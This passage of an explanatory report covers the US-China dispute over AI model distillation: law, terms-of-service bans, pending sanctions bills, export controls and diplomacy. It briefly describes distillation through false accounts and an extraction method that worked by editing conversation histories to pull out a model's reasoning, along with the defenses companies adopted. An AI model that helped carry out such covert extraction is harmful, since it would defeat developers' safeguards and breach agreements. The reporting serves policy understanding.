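Chinese law might also cover the use of false accounts. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids a business to use fraud or evade technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. Anthropic might struggle to use the law because the company doesn't serve China. The commerce ministry said the American accusation has no basis in law, but a Chinese competitor that did the same thing to Moonshot would have difficulty making that argument in China.

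If the allegations are true, the law thus supports Washington's distinction between Nvidia and Moonshot. It gives less support for calling the conduct "theft", because the clearest wrongs would be broken promises and false identities, and a court might find that nobody took any property.

### Are regional bans unfair?

The commerce ministry responds to the point about permission by arguing that some of the rules are illegitimate. In its September statement, it said that certain American AI companies abuse a competitive advantage by writing broad regional restrictions and other 霸王条款 into their user agreements. The phrase, literally "overlord clauses", is a common Chinese term for unfair terms that a powerful business imposes on its customers. The ministry suspected that Washington's distillation charges were meant to give these clauses official support.

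The complaint has some merit for ordinary use. A programmer at Moonshot has no lawful way to use Claude, while an American programmer can buy access in minutes. Anthropic's rule is based on who owns the company, regardless of what the programmer does.

The argument that regional restrictions are unfair does much less to excuse distillation. If Anthropic dropped its restrictions, Moonshot could open an account but still could not use it to train a competing model. American startups are under the same ban. The ministry would have to show that this ban is also unfair, which would be awkward because Moonshot and Z.ai impose it too.

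The ministry would have a stronger objection to how Congress proposes to use these terms. The main House bill against distillation defines extraction largely by violations of terms of service, a definition the Center for Data Innovation criticizes as too broad. Under such a law, a clause in Anthropic's terms could help decide whether a foreign company faces federal sanctions. That would give private terms the kind of official backing the ministry complained about.

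American investors also dislike the ban on using a model's outputs to train competing models. Sequoia proposes that closed laboratories sell training rights to approved companies in the United States and allied countries. Audits would enforce limits on which abilities a buyer may copy. This would help American startups, but it would also strengthen the ministry's argument, since an American company could openly buy rights that a Chinese company would be refused because of its nationality.

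### The books that American companies trained on

Critics also object that American developers themselves trained on other people's work without asking. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) describes the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems as "fraught". The Fudan commentary uses Anthropic as its example. Authors sued the company for allegedly downloading about seven million pirated books, and in September 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion.

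The ruling in that case is more relevant to this dispute than the size of the settlement. In June 2025 the judge treated training on lawfully acquired books as fair use but let the authors' claims over the pirated copies proceed. Kratsios applies a similar rule to distillation. He accepts the technique but objects to covert ways of getting the outputs. By that rule, Anthropic was wrong to take pirated books, as was Moonshot if it used false accounts.

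Anthropic can therefore object to false accounts without contradicting the ruling. It has a harder time calling distillation itself theft. It can say that its customers signed an agreement and the authors' readers did not, but that is an argument about contract.

### What Washington has threatened and enacted

The US government has threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions since spring, but the main measure it has completed restricts computing power. The table gives the latest reported status of each measure.

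| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Public list of attackers, with possible export restrictions and sanctions | Passed a House committee in April, still not law in mid-November |
| Entity List additions | Exporters would need a licence to supply the listed companies | Panel approved over 100 companies by June, administration held off |
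| Section 1651 of the Senate defense bill | Pentagon ban on many Chinese models and on models derived from them | Approved in committee, not law in mid-October |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Ban on Chinese models across the federal government | Introduced on 1 October |
| Bipartisan bill on federal guidance | Guidance against foreign distillation | Announced in October |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | Licences for Chinese access to large amounts of advanced US computing power abroad | In force since 19 November |

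The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Under the bill, officials would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted abilities from American models and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. Just Security explains that they would then publish the list and decide by majority vote whether to add each entity to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The president could also freeze an entity's property but would not have to, so the government could bargain by holding off if a laboratory stopped its campaign. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the work would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

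The bill would also help settle how much distillation matters, because officials would have to examine its role in each laboratory's work.

The opening lines of U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) limit the bill's aim to protecting "closed-source, American-owned" models from foreign adversaries. That aim does not include stopping an American company from using false accounts to distill Kimi's paid service. A government may reasonably protect its own companies first, but the bill would not create a general rule against covert distillation.

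The administration has been slower than Congress to name companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. No company had been added to the list over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the listings and passage of H.R. 8283. Hansen defines distillation as training through "false accounts", which would exclude everything Nvidia and Thinking Machines did.

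*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would help companies counter foreign distillation campaigns. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, so American companies that build software on Chinese models could lose their government customers.

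Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill is the measure most relevant to China's claim. It would apply to models whose weights or training outputs derive substantially from those of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and Zhou reports that it names distillation as one way this can happen. Its drafters evidently believed that American products might contain distilled Chinese models. Depending on what "substantially" means, the Pentagon might have to stop using Inkling or some of Nvidia's Nemotron models, even though American companies made them lawfully. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported in mid-October that the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee.

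A general ban on downloaded Chinese models would face legal obstacles. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who has argued that courts might treat a download as an exempt transfer of information, not a service the government can prohibit. K3's licence makes this defence less useful because large American hosts now need a contract with Moonshot, which sanctions can stop more easily than a download. Moonshot's attempt to earn money from K3 may therefore have made the model easier for Washington to restrict.

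The computing rule already affects the accused companies, though it isn't a penalty for distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the interval between major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The sources also said Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of American companies' safeguards against distillation. These accounts are anonymous, but they suggest that distillation had been useful enough to Z.ai that losing it helped delay the model.

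Companies' own safeguards may also have reduced the pressure for sanctions. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories to extract reasoning, banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, suggested that such defenses reduce the need for immediate government intervention.

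### What Beijing has threatened and proposed

In July, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that materially harm Chinese interests, according to MLex's *China warns US against sanctions on Chinese AI companies over model distillation* (2026). In September it warned that it would retaliate if Washington used distillation as a pretext to contain Chinese AI companies, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026), but it did not specify any countermeasure. The ministry directed both threats at American sanctions and did not threaten American companies over distillation of Chinese models.

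China could respond more directly by closing off its models. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting overseas access to advanced models, including some not yet released, but had announced no final policy. American companies could keep using the versions they had already downloaded, but they would lose access to newer teacher models and their current lawful way of learning from Chinese models.

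On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of restricted models but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and give new open-source exports a simpler licensing process. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

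The draft would therefore leave American developers free to distill the Chinese models they already have. Future releases are less certain, because even a simple licensing process lets officials refuse. If they refused often, the ministry would find it harder to contrast Chinese openness with American restrictions.

### The bilateral dialogue

The two governments have continued to discuss AI. In September, China's commerce ministry said the countries' leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that it was willing to hold constructive and professional discussions there. Later that month, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails"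 but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have penalized a company specifically for distillation. H.R. 8283 is still a proposal, and there are no reports that Washington has sanctioned Moonshot. China is not known to have fined, sued or restricted any American company for training on a Chinese model's outputs. It would have little reason to, since it defends the practice as normal.
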